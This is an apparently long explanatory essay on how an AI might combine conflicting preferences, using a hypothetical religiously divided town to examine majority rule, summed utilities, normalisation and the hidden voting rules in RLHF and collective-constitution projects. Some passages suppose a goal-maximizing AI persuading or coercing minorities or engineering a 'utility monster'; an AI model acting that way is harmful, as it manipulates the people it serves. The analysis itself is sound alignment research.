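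If the list had included enough slightly different versions of tolerance, the 48 could have blocked law A too. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a source of options that is broadly acceptable to the voters. A suitably neutral language model might be enough for their purposes. But a superintelligence could generate any number of variations on any outcome, so which ones go on the list might matter more than the vote.

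### Constitutional rights

A constitution could exempt some things from being decided by a vote. But if 51 residents can amend it, it doesn't protect the other 49. If nobody can amend it, the people who wrote it have made their own views about rights permanent, including any mistakes.

The other difficulty, as Cederborg points out, is that a clever AI could get around constraints outside its goal. If the constitution forbids forcing anyone to change religion, an AI that serves the majority could still persuade B's children one by one, or make life as a member of B lonely and inconvenient. The constitution would have to rule out every such method. The alternative is to make protecting each person part of the AI's goal, but then it would no longer simply be doing what the majority wants.

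Cederborg illustrates the conflict with Dave, who likes to crack his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else wants the AI to change him so that he stops liking it. Nobody has any view about autonomy, and the change would have no side effects. An AI that does what the group wants would change Dave, while an AI that gave him a real say over its preferences about him would leave him alone. A supporter of rights would see this as an argument for leaving Dave alone, but it also means that his safety depends on those rights, because the majority wants him changed.

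Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that rights can conflict even with what everybody prefers. His example concerns a scandalous novel that either a prude or a libertine might read. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine enjoy it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

If each man has the right to decide what he reads, the prude doesn't read the book and the libertine does. Yet both would prefer that the prude read it instead of the libertine. An AI that respected their rights would have to refuse a unanimous request to force the book on the prude, unless the prude waived his right.

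### Repeated votes

Losing a vote in a democracy is more bearable because you might win the next one. But the members of A have such a narrow majority that if two of them converted to B, A would lose the next vote on law A. They therefore have good reason to make the law permanent while they can. A superintelligence could do this for them, and the members of B would then have no chance to reverse the law in a later vote.

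The designers could forbid the AI to do anything irreversible. That would rule out many of the worst outcomes, but it would also limit majority rule further, because today's majority could not get any irreversible change it wanted. Regular votes are not enough if the same people always win, as they would if the AI kept every child in its parents' faith.

Repeated votes are more promising when majorities shift. In the second town, each alliance would lose the next vote to another alliance. Over three votes, every faith would get 10, 11 and −50, an average of about −10, compared with 9 under tolerance. People who foresaw this might agree to tolerance instead of forming alliances. In the first town, the members of A would not have this reason to compromise as long as they were sure of keeping their majority.

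## Adding up strengths of preference

Majority rule picks law A in the town because it ignores how much people care. The obvious fix is for the AI to add up all the residents' utilities for each option and carry out the option with the highest total.

Tolerance then scores 900, law A −1,890, law B −2,610 and punishment −98,990, so the AI chooses tolerance. Tolerance also has the highest total in the harsher cases. Option H, under which everyone lives by law A and the AI hurts the 49 outsiders as much as it can, is worth 10.1 to each member of A. If it is worth −1,000 to each outsider, its total is about −48,500. In the second town, where any two faiths can ally against the third, tolerance totals 900 and all three alliances have negative totals.

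So adding up strengths of preference fixes the problem with majority rule if people report their preferences honestly and a point represents the same amount of caring for everyone. Neither condition is easy to meet, and even when both hold, a few people may care so much that they outweigh everyone else.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Earlier utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill mostly took adding for granted, as *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) points out. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi tried to prove that adding was the right method, starting from how people rank gambles.

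In this framework, a person's utilities describe which gambles they would accept. A member of A rates law A at 10, tolerance at 9 and law B at −50, so they would give up tolerance for a gamble between the two laws only if the chance of law A were greater than 59 in 60.

Applied to an AI, the theorem has three premises:

- Each person's ranking of gambles obeys expected utility theory.
- The AI's ranking of gambles obeys it too.
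- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the AI.

Expected utility theory has four axioms. The first two are that you can compare any two gambles and that your preferences never run in a circle. The third is that mixing the same chance of something else into both gambles doesn't change which one you prefer. The fourth is that nothing is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

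From these premises, Harsanyi concluded that the AI must rank options by a weighted sum:

W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b

Here W(x) is the AI's score for option x, u₁(x) is the first person's utility for it, and a₁ is the weight the AI gives that person. The constant b doesn't affect the ranking. If the AI also prefers any change that is better for someone and worse for nobody, all the weights are positive.

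Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the main step with fruit. Ann wants an apple, Bob wants a strawberry, and both like coconuts least. One coin toss gives them either the apple and the strawberry or a coconut each. Another gives either Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, or Bob his strawberry and Ann a coconut. Ann has an even chance of her apple in both tosses, and Bob has an even chance of his strawberry, so neither minds which toss the AI uses. By the third premise, the AI must be indifferent too. If it scores two coconuts at 0, then its score for both people getting the fruit they want must equal its score for only Ann getting hers plus its score for only Bob getting his.

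This step assumes that the AI can choose each person's outcome separately, which Harsanyi made explicit only in 1992. The AI can't do this in the town, because everybody gets the same law, so more than one set of weights may fit the same ranking. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) describes Harsanyi's original proof as mistaken, but later proofs establish the theorem in other ways. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that when the premises nearly hold, the AI's ranking is still close to a weighted sum.

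The biggest gap in the argument is that it doesn't determine the weights. In the town, law A beats tolerance if each member of A counts for more than about 56 times as much as anyone else. Punishment beats tolerance if F counts for more than 9,990 times as much. An AI with either set of weights would satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, under which it makes no difference who has which level of well-being. But the principle makes sense only if we can compare one person's well-being with another's.

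The theorem also doesn't show that the utilities measure well-being. The economist Amartya Sen objected that a person's choices between gambles may reflect caution about risk as well as how good the outcomes are for them. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a higher total utility than one person with 10 and another with none, although the total well-being is the same. An AI that added these utilities would favour people who are badly off, which is a respectable moral view but isn't classical utilitarianism.

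### Comparing one person's points with another's

Harsanyi thought that people compare utilities all the time. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), he gives the example of someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who wonders which friend would enjoy it most. The person only has to compare how much each friend's utility would rise, and doesn't need to know which friend is happier overall. A utilitarian AI likewise needs to compare only gains and losses, but it has to measure them all in the same unit.

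He argued that people differ because of their genes, upbringing and experience, and that the same psychological laws determine how these causes affect everyone's utility. If we knew the laws, we could work out how much the concert would mean to each friend. We don't know them well, so our comparisons are often wrong, especially across cultures, but he saw no reason to call the comparisons meaningless.

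Harsanyi admitted some hard cases. If a group of people claims to get enormous pleasure from an obscure kind of abstract art, an outsider who feels nothing may have no way to tell whether they are deceiving themselves. He took comfort in thinking that few political decisions depend on such cases, but the town's main decision does. An atheist would have much the same difficulty judging how much it means to a member of A that the whole town keeps A's law.

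A superintelligence would know far more than we do about people's minds, but it would still need a unit for comparing the strength of their preferences. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* defends such comparisons using an old idea, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. If the AI counted each such increase as one point for everyone, people who notice smaller differences would get more points from the same improvement in their lives. It could measure brain activity instead, but this would assume that the same activity is equally good for everyone. Both methods measure happiness, so neither would capture how strongly people want other things, such as a believer's desire that God's law be obeyed.

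In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) offer a more general solution. They look for a change that adds the same amount to everyone's utility wherever they start, as an extra dollar would for people who value every dollar equally. Any such change can serve as a common unit. But some sets of preferences have no common unit, and others have several, which can lead to different choices. Harsanyi's sum is one possibility, and scaling everyone's utilities to the same range gives another. Someone would have to choose a unit on moral or practical grounds, and people who expect to lose under one unit have reason to argue for another.

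### Exaggeration

Now suppose the town has agreed on a unit, and the AI asks people for their figures. The members of A know that honest answers will lead to tolerance, so they report 10,000 for law A instead of 10. The 48 people in faith B or with no religion protect themselves by reporting −10,000. Law A now totals 510,000 − 480,000 = 30,000. If nobody changes their figures for the other options, tolerance still totals 900, and law A wins.

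The 48 could also claim that tolerance is worth 10,000 to them, but the members of A could cancel this out by rating it at −10,000. Once everyone exaggerates as much as possible, each person adds or subtracts the same amount, so the AI is back to majority rule.

This assumes that the AI limits how large a number people can report. Without a limit, F could report a trillion for punishment, someone else could answer with a quadrillion, and whoever reported last would decide what happens to the town. A limit prevents F from doing this, but it also removes most of the information about intensity that made adding attractive.

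Better rules can't fully solve the problem, because practically every voting rule sometimes rewards people for misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite each proved this in the 1970s. *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* (Endriss, 2024) states the theorem for rules that choose a single winner from at least three options, without using chance, and under which any option could win. If such a rule never rewards a dishonest ballot, it is a dictatorship, in which one particular person's favourite always wins.

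The original theorem is about rankings, but asking for strengths of preference or letting the AI choose at random does little to avoid the problem. The economist Aanund Hylland proved this, and Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005) give a simpler proof in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*. They scale each person's utilities so that their favourite option gets 1 and their worst gets 0, and they require that if everyone has the same favourite, it wins. Under these conditions, the only rules that never reward dishonesty are random dictatorships, which pick a person by lottery, with chances fixed in advance, and carry out that person's favourite.

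If one of the 100 residents were drawn at random to choose the outcome, a method called random dictatorship, law A would have a 51% chance, law B 39%, tolerance 9% and punishment 1%. The average value would be about −24 points for each member of A, −31 for each member of B and −54 for each person without a religion. No one could gain by lying about their preferences, but everyone except F would be far better off with tolerance. Dutta and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which 1,000 voters each have a different favourite but agree on the second-best option, which random dictatorship never chooses.

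However, they found that some other rules are also safe from dishonesty if people can't have arbitrarily small differences in utility between options. As the smallest allowed difference shrinks towards zero, these rules converge on random dictatorship.

The AI in these examples already knows what everyone wants, so it could ignore what people report and use how strongly they really feel. This would stop people from lying, but they would still gain by caring more. A religious group that taught its children to find tolerance unbearable would get more of what it wanted than one that taught them to accept it. Over a few generations, an AI that measured feelings perfectly might produce a town where hardly anyone could bear to compromise.

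### People who really care that much

F would be dangerous even if nobody exaggerated. The other 99 residents' scores for punishment add up to −99,000, and tolerance scores 900, so punishment scores higher overall if F values it at more than 99,900 points. The AI would then be right, by its own standard, to make the other 99 residents suffer to satisfy F.

The British philosopher R. M. Hare worked on a similar problem. He held that if you say someone should suffer for being a heretic, you must accept that you should suffer too if you were the heretic. This puts most people off persecution. But in *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare discussed fanatics who accept even this, such as a Nazi who sincerely agrees that he should be killed if he turns out to be Jewish.

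In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare later replied that the Nazi hasn't fully imagined being the victim. If he had, he would have acquired a wish, as strong as the victim's own, not to be killed in that position. He would have to weigh his ideal against one such wish for each victim, and the ideal would almost certainly lose. If the ideal were strong enough to win anyway, the fanatic would be right under Hare's theory. Hare accepted this but thought that no real person cares that much about an ideal.

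He is probably right about lone fanatics. F's wish would have to be about 100 times as strong as each neighbour's wish to escape punishment, and billions of times as strong in a world of eight billion people. Nothing we know about human brains suggests that the strength of people's desires varies that much.

Hare's reply is much less reassuring when many people have a mild hostile preference and there are few victims. Suppose 99 residents would each gain 11 points from seeing one heretic punished, and the heretic would lose 1,000. The AI punishes him, because the others gain 1,089. In a world of eight billion, they would each need to gain only a millionth of a point, for a total of nearly 8,000. Majority rule has the same defect, and adding was supposed to cure it. (Harsanyi would have left antisocial preferences out of the sum, a repair with difficulties of its own.)

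An AI that maximizes the sum can also sacrifice people when nobody is hostile. In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. If the monster gets 1,000 points from a meal that would give anyone else 10, a utilitarian AI feeds the monster and lets everyone else go hungry, as long as the monster keeps gaining more points than the others lose.

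No such creature exists, but a superintelligence might be able to build one, or turn F into one. It would have a reason to do so if it was told to maximize total utility. Its designers could prevent this by counting only the preferences people had before the AI was switched on, but it would then have to ignore later changes of mind and the preferences of anyone born afterwards.

### Salvation without limit

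For some believers, no earthly good compares with salvation. If there is any chance that law A would bring more people to heaven, they would accept any earthly loss to get it passed. This preference violates the last axiom of expected utility theory, under which a small enough chance of the best outcome must be worse than the certainty of something merely good. No ordinary number can describe what heaven is worth to these believers, so Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply to them.

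The designers might represent heaven's value as infinity. But if a believer has a 90% chance of heaven under law A and a 10% chance under tolerance, both options have infinite value for them, because a tenth of infinity is still infinity. The sum is then the same for both options, although the believer clearly prefers law A. If a member of B is equally certain that law A leads to hell, their utility for it is minus infinity. Infinity minus infinity is undefined, so law A has no total, whatever the other 98 people want.

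One repair is to compare chances of salvation first and use ordinary points only to break ties. The AI could then rank the options again, but everything that happens on earth would become a tie-breaker. If punishing 99 people gave one believer an extra one-in-a-billion chance of heaven, and nobody else's chances changed, the AI would punish them. It would also have to decide whose estimate of the chances to use, since A and B disagree about what leads to heaven. (Differences in belief cause trouble for the sum even when all the stakes are finite.)

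Replacing infinity with a very large number doesn't help much. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord give an example about one person's moral uncertainty. Someone is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism but gives the remaining 0.0001% to a view on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If they multiply each view's stakes by its probability, they should almost never lie, even to save billions of people. A believer with stakes that high would dominate the sum in the same way. To prevent this, the AI would have to limit how much anyone's preferences can count.

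### Giving everyone an equal say

Normalisation does this by rescaling each person's utilities before adding them. MacAskill and colleagues write mainly about weighing moral theories, but they also present their methods as ways to combine people's preferences. They aim to give everyone an equal say, and tentatively conclude that the best way is to give everyone's utilities the same variance. Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean.

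One of their arguments is geometric. Everyone starts out indifferent between all the options and is allowed to move the same distance away from indifference. If we measure that distance in a straight line, people who move equally far end up with equal variance in their preferences. A person with many concerns has to spread the movement over many options, while someone who cares about only one option can put it all there.

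In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg shows how much power this could give a single person. He imagines Bob, who values exactly one of the options open to the AI and thinks all the others equally worthless. Suppose there are n options and the AI gives them equal weight. We can work out the gap between Bob's favourite and everything else after rescaling:

- Let Bob's favourite be worth g and every other option 0. The mean is g/n, and the variance is g²(n − 1)/n².
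- Setting the variance to 1 gives g = n/√(n − 1), which is very close to √n when n is large.
- Let an ordinary person like half the options equally and dislike the other half equally, with a gap of h between them. Every option is h/2 from the mean, so the variance is h²/4. Setting this to 1 gives h = 2.

If eight billion ordinary people all dislike Bob's favourite, they lose 2 points each, or 16 billion in total. Bob outvotes them once √n exceeds 16 billion, which means n is greater than about 2.6 × 10²⁰. A superintelligence choosing how to arrange the world would have far more options than that.

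F is like Bob, since F cares only about punishment. With the town's four options, F's gap is about 2.3 and tolerance wins easily. But if the AI listed 40,000 options and only one satisfied F, the gap would be 200. If the other 99 residents each liked half the options and disliked the other half, their opposing gaps could total only 198.

Someone like Bob needn't have an exotic goal, though Bob may sound too strange to exist because he doesn't care whether he himself is happy or in agony. Suppose the AI must choose which of 68 religious rules to enforce, and can enforce any combination, which gives it 2⁶⁸ options, or about 3 × 10²⁰. A fanatic who wants all 68 enforced, and thinks a world that leaves out even one is worthless, would outvote humanity.

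In this example, the size of the gap also depends heavily on how the AI counts options. If it listed only "all the rules", "some of the rules" and "none of the rules", the same fanatic would have a gap of about 2.1, hardly more than anyone else's, even though the world and the fanatic's wishes would be the same. If Bob's favourite appeared on the list in a million slightly different versions that all satisfied him, his gap would be a thousand times smaller.

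Cederborg replies that however we count, ordinary people will have many options close to their best and many close to their worst. This is good reason to think their gaps will stay small. It doesn't settle the size of Bob's gap, which depends on how small a share of the list satisfies him. Cederborg addresses this by making Bob extremely picky. Bob wants the AI to replace itself with one exact successor as soon as possible, and nothing merely close to that will satisfy him.

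MacAskill and colleagues weight options by how probable they seemed before any evidence came in, rather than simply counting them. If Bob's favourite has a 1% share of the weight, his gap is about 10. He outvotes eight billion people only if his favourite's share is below about 4 in 10²¹. Nobody has an uncontroversial way to assign such weights to every possible future, so whoever chose them would also choose how much power Bob has.

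The paper considers several other measures of spread. One of its own proposals equalises the average distance from the median option, and another equalises the average difference between two randomly chosen options. Cederborg says that Bob wins under both, and the same calculation shows that Bob would need far fewer options. The table gives approximate gaps for large n, with all options weighted equally.

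| What the AI equalises | Ordinary person's gap | Bob's gap | Options Bob needs to outvote 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 2 | √n | 2.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Average distance from the median | 2 | n | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Average difference between two options | 2 | n/2 | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Best minus average | 2 | 1 | Bob never wins |
| Best minus worst (range) | 1 | 1 | Bob never wins |

Equalising the distance between a person's best option and their average gives Bob less influence than anyone else. But it gives enormous influence to his opposite, someone who hates exactly one option and likes all the others equally. The gap between the option this person hates and the others would be about n, so they could block any option they chose, including tolerance.

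Range normalisation avoids both problems. It scores each person's favourite option 1 and their worst 0, so no one can count for more than anyone else, however many options there are. In the town, tolerance totals 98.9, law A 96.1 and punishment 1.

MacAskill and colleagues reject range normalisation because it favours people who sort all acts into just two categories, such as permitted and forbidden. They imagine Sophie, who gives 1% credence to an absolute ban on lying and 99% to a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. Range normalisation treats a lie under the first view as equal in badness to those ten billion lives under the second. Even at 1% credence, this makes lying so bad that Sophie may not lie to a murderer at her door to save her family.

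Something similar can happen in the town. Suppose three members of A become fanatics for their own law and consider tolerance and punishment as worthless as law B. Under range normalisation, each fanatic gains a full point if the AI chooses law A instead of tolerance. The 48 people who object lose only about 0.06 points each, or 2.8 in total, because punishment is so much worse for them that it takes up most of their scale. Law A therefore beats tolerance by 96.1 points to 95.9. If the AI took punishment off the list, the objectors' losses would fill nearly their whole scale and tolerance would win comfortably. Which law everyone lives under therefore depends on whether the list includes an option that only F wants.

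Normalisation also gives people a new reason to lie. Under range normalisation, any member of A could help law A win by pretending to be one of the three fanatics. Under equal variance, anyone could gain even more by pretending to be Bob. If everyone in the town claimed to care only about their favourite option, the option with the most supporters would win, and the AI would impose law A with 51 votes.

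## How present AI systems combine conflicting judgements

AI companies already have to combine the judgements of people who disagree. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which first learn to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. The companies then adjust the models using people's ratings of their answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Engineers usually describe RLHF as estimating what people like. Halpern, Micha and colleagues argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of recent research, that it also aggregates preferences whenever the raters disagree, and that the usual description hides which rule it uses to do so.

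### From ratings to rewards

Raters see a prompt and two possible answers, and choose the one they prefer. Engineers use many such choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers. They then use reinforcement learning to make the language model give high-scoring answers more often, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

The standard formula for fitting the scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, the chance that a rater prefers a is:

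P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer one point ahead wins 73% of the time, and one three points ahead wins 95%. Engineers look for the scores that make the choices they collected most probable.

The formula gives each answer one score and takes no account of who is rating it. It suits a single rater who knows which answer is better but sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose 100 raters with the views of the town's residents compare law A with tolerance. The 51 members of A choose law A, 48 people choose tolerance and F tosses a coin, so law A wins 51.5% of the time on average. The best fit puts law A 0.06 points ahead. A town of 100 identical people who could barely tell the two options apart would produce the same scores, because the reward model treats a bitter religious division as noise.

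The last stage of training can magnify even a lead as small as 0.06 points. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(k·r), where r is the answer's score and k is larger when the penalty for drifting from the original model is weaker. If k is 100 and the language model was equally likely to recommend law A and tolerance at first, it ends up recommending law A about 400 times as often. The 48 people who chose tolerance would almost never see their view in its answers. Halpern and colleagues call this kind of narrowing preference collapse.

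### The hidden Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when raters compare more than two answers, the reward model ranks the answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. Under this rule, each voter gives 0 points to their last choice, 1 to the next, and so on up the list, and the option with the most points wins.

The proof assumes unlimited ratings, pairs of answers drawn at random with equal chances, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. If the scores predict that an answer will win less often than it really does, raising its score improves the fit. At the best fit, each answer's predicted share of wins therefore equals its actual share. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted share, so the scores rank the answers by how often they win. The Borda count produces the same ranking, because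 each voter gives an option one point for every rival they would choose it over.

In the town, residents who are indifferent between options split the points for those places equally.

| Option | Each member of A (51) | Each member of B (39) | Each member of N (9) | F (1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 208 |
| Law A | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 206.5 |
| Law B | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 182.5 |
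| Punishment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Tolerance wins under the Borda count, although it would lose a direct vote against law A, because its larger margin over law B makes up for that loss. Tolerance beats law B by 60.5 to 39.5, while law A beats law B by only 56 to 44. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable options over those with narrower but stronger support. In a religious conflict, a bland result may be the best one available, though critics complain that the method rewards blandness.

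The Borda count also does better than majority rule with option H, which combines law A with hurting the outsiders. If we add H, it comes fourth of five options, with 228 points against 257 for tolerance, because nearly all the outsiders rank H at or near the bottom.

But tolerance's lead over law A in the original list is only 1.5 points, and it doesn't reflect how much anyone would suffer. Lying could also easily overturn it. If two of the 51 members of A claimed to prefer law B to tolerance, tolerance would drop to 206 points and law A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that RLHF gives raters the same incentive to misreport their preferences, because it follows the same rule.

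### Choosing what raters see

Suppose the company running the comparisons leaves out law B, perhaps because it has no chance of winning. With three options left, each resident gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. Law A now wins by 150.5 points to 147.5. Nobody has changed their mind about law A or tolerance, but tolerance no longer gets credit for being the better alternative to law B. (Borda breaks the condition in Arrow's theorem that rules out this sort of influence.)

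The company can make law A win by showing law B less often, without removing it completely. If the company picks the two options in each comparison independently, law A wins as soon as law B appears less than two-thirds as often as each of the others. In real training, a language model usually writes the answers that raters compare, so how often a view appears depends partly on what the model tends to write.

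Language models also tend to produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues report that adding near-duplicates can change the scores that a standard reward model gives to other answers. This could undo the protection against H. Suppose the list includes two more versions of H, which the members of A like slightly less than the original but more than law A, and which the outsiders find as terrible as the original. H now wins by 379 points to tolerance's 355, because each new version gives the members of A another option to rank below H and above tolerance.

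One fix is to give less weight to answers that closely resemble others. This makes the scores much more stable, but somebody has to decide what counts as close. Two drafts of a religious law may differ only in a clause that extends it to unbelievers. A measure of text similarity would treat the drafts as near-duplicates, but the 9 residents without a religion would see that clause as the only thing that matters.

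Engineers can also change the voting rule when they prepare the data. Many projects collect several ratings for each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the town, law A wins all three of its contests and tolerance wins two, so this seemingly routine data cleaning would be enough to impose law A.

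A real reward model also cannot score each answer independently, because it uses the same parameters to score all of them. These shared parameters let it score answers that no rater has seen, but they also mean that fitting some comparisons better can make it fit others worse. Researchers have constructed cases in which every rater prefers one answer and the reward model still scores the other higher. The Borda result is therefore a guide to the standard method's target, and a particular chatbot may depart from it in either direction.

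### What comparisons leave out

A choice between two answers doesn't directly show how much the rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families pay for college. RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This saves most users a little time, but some poorer students may never learn how they could afford to go.

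Better methods of fitting the scores cannot fully solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if every rater always picks the answer they prefer, even unlimited comparisons are not enough to reliably rank answers by average utility, because two populations can make the same choices but differ greatly in how much they care about them.

Mistakes can help because people make more of them when their preference is weak, so their inconsistency reveals how little they care. Suppose the residents' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with 10 utility points counting as one point of score. A member of A prefers law A to tolerance by 1 utility point, so they pick it only 52.5% of the time. A member of B prefers tolerance by 59 points and picks it 99.7% of the time. Tolerance then wins about 73% of the comparisons, even though a majority of the town prefers law A.

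Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use this idea to work out how badly a training method can do. They define a method's distortion as the best average utility a language model could achieve, divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population on which it does worst. They put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, where β measures how consistently people pick what they prefer.

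If each person provides only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2)(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β). The table shows this lower bound for three values of β.

| β | How often people pick an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

At β = 5, even the best method would give some populations only about 40% of the average utility they could have had. For large β, RLHF's distortion is at least about β, roughly twice the minimum, even if training doesn't limit how far the language model can move from its original behaviour. If training must keep the model close to that behaviour, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. It has no upper limit when the two answers in each comparison are not chosen independently. These are worst cases for invented populations,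 so they don't measure how much ordinary chatbot users lose.

Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the minimum. It looks for a way of answering that would win at least half of its comparisons against any other. In the simplest setting this is the maximal lottery, which is certain to impose law A, the Condorcet winner, if the residents always choose what they prefer. It then gives a worse result in the town than the Borda count, despite having the best guarantee on average utility, because consistent choices make that guarantee almost useless. People may be most consistent on religious questions, since a believer who would gain very little from law A might still choose it every time on principle.

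Distortion can also be low when the outcome is a catastrophe for some people. If we remove punishment from the list and rescale the town's utilities so that −50 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1, tolerance is worth 0.98 on average, while law A, still a catastrophe for the 49 outsiders, is worth 0.52. The ratio is only 1.9.

Asking people for a little more information would help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the kinds of raters and how common each is. The time someone takes to choose may also indicate how much they care.

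Siththaranjan and colleagues tried a reward model that learns a range of scores for each answer instead of one. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model trained on both kinds of rating scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time. When the researchers instead judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range of scores, this fell to 13.4%, while accuracy at picking out helpful answers fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

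The same caution, applied to the town, would count heavily against law A because the outsiders hate it. But the bottom 1% of a town of 100 is one person, so if F hated tolerance enough, F could block it.

### Different answers for different people

If half of a chatbot's users want one answer and half want another, a policy that treats all users alike satisfies half of them on average, but one that takes into account who is asking can satisfy them all. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a training method that uses users' group memberships to extend the best possible distortion guarantee to every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap.

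The method was tested on people's ratings of four coffees, after training on one simulated comparison per person. In the group that did worst, the average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Minorities would benefit from a method like this if the list of groups included them. But coffee is an easy case, because what one person drinks doesn't make anyone else's coffee worse.

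A chatbot can help a member of group A keep law A and help their neighbour keep law B, but it cannot make the whole town live under both laws. Tolerating both laws is the closest the town can come to giving each person a separate answer, but members of group A would not get their wish that other people keep law A too.

Chatbot users can also ignore a bad answer or try another company's model, and companies can retrain their models, whereas law A would be permanent. The superintelligence in the town, however, already knows how much everyone cares, so it would avoid the losses from relying on comparisons. Its designers would still have to choose between counting wins, adding utilities and some other rule. The example of RLHF suggests they might pick a convenient formula without treating the choice as a decision about whose wishes should prevail.

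### Asking the public for principles

The result also depends on who the raters are. Mishra reported in 2023 that about half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi, probably because labour in those countries was cheap, and that OpenAI favoured raters who agreed with its researchers. Favouring such raters reduces disagreement in the data but not among the chatbot's users.

Anthropic developed an alternative called constitutional AI, which replaces many of the human ratings. People write a list of principles, and an AI model judges which of two answers fits a principle better. People then disagree about which principles to include. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to help write such a list. The sample was meant to represent the country by age, gender, income and region, but included only people somewhat familiar with generative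 AI.

In Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The voting software found two groups with different opinions, and the organisers kept only the statements that enough people in each group agreed with. They dropped "AI should be an ordained minister" because few people supported it. They also dropped a statement that AI should put the common good before individual rights and one that favoured individual liberty over collective welfare, because the two groups disagreed about them.

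Requiring agreement in both groups protects each from the other, but it doesn't protect smaller groups that the software fails to detect, which might include the town's 9 residents without a religion.

Dropping a divisive statement from a chatbot's principles leaves the disagreement unresolved. A chatbot with no principle about liberty and the common good still has to answer questions about compulsory vaccination, and its answers will reflect its other principles, the text it learned from and the rest of its training.

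The organisers also affected the outcome by removing hateful, irrelevant and duplicate statements, among others, and then merging similar ones. Anthropic says that keeping the duplicates might have represented majority opinion better, and that it isn't sure it struck the right balance.

Anthropic trained one small model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own principles. People who used the models found them about equally helpful and harmless, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test of nine kinds of social stereotype. Anthropic also compared the models' answers to survey questions with those of different groups of Americans. Both models' answers were slightly closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives, and the difference was statistically significant.

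*Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more international exercise that year by OpenAI, whose Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The company recruited about 1,000 people who could read English and lived in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices.

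OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. This is limited evidence of consensus, because the average would be the same whether every participant disagreed with the model a fifth of the time or a fifth of the participants disagreed with it every time. OpenAI concedes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec.

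The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI focused on changes that participants broadly agreed on and left disagreements among them to future research. Its staff reviewed the proposals, adopted some, and rejected or postponed others. Proposals that affected the most basic rules were the least likely to be adopted.

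Two secondary accounts, OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), report that OpenAI did not adopt two proposals at the time. One would have let its models tailor political content to particular audiences, and the other would have allowed erotica for consenting adults.

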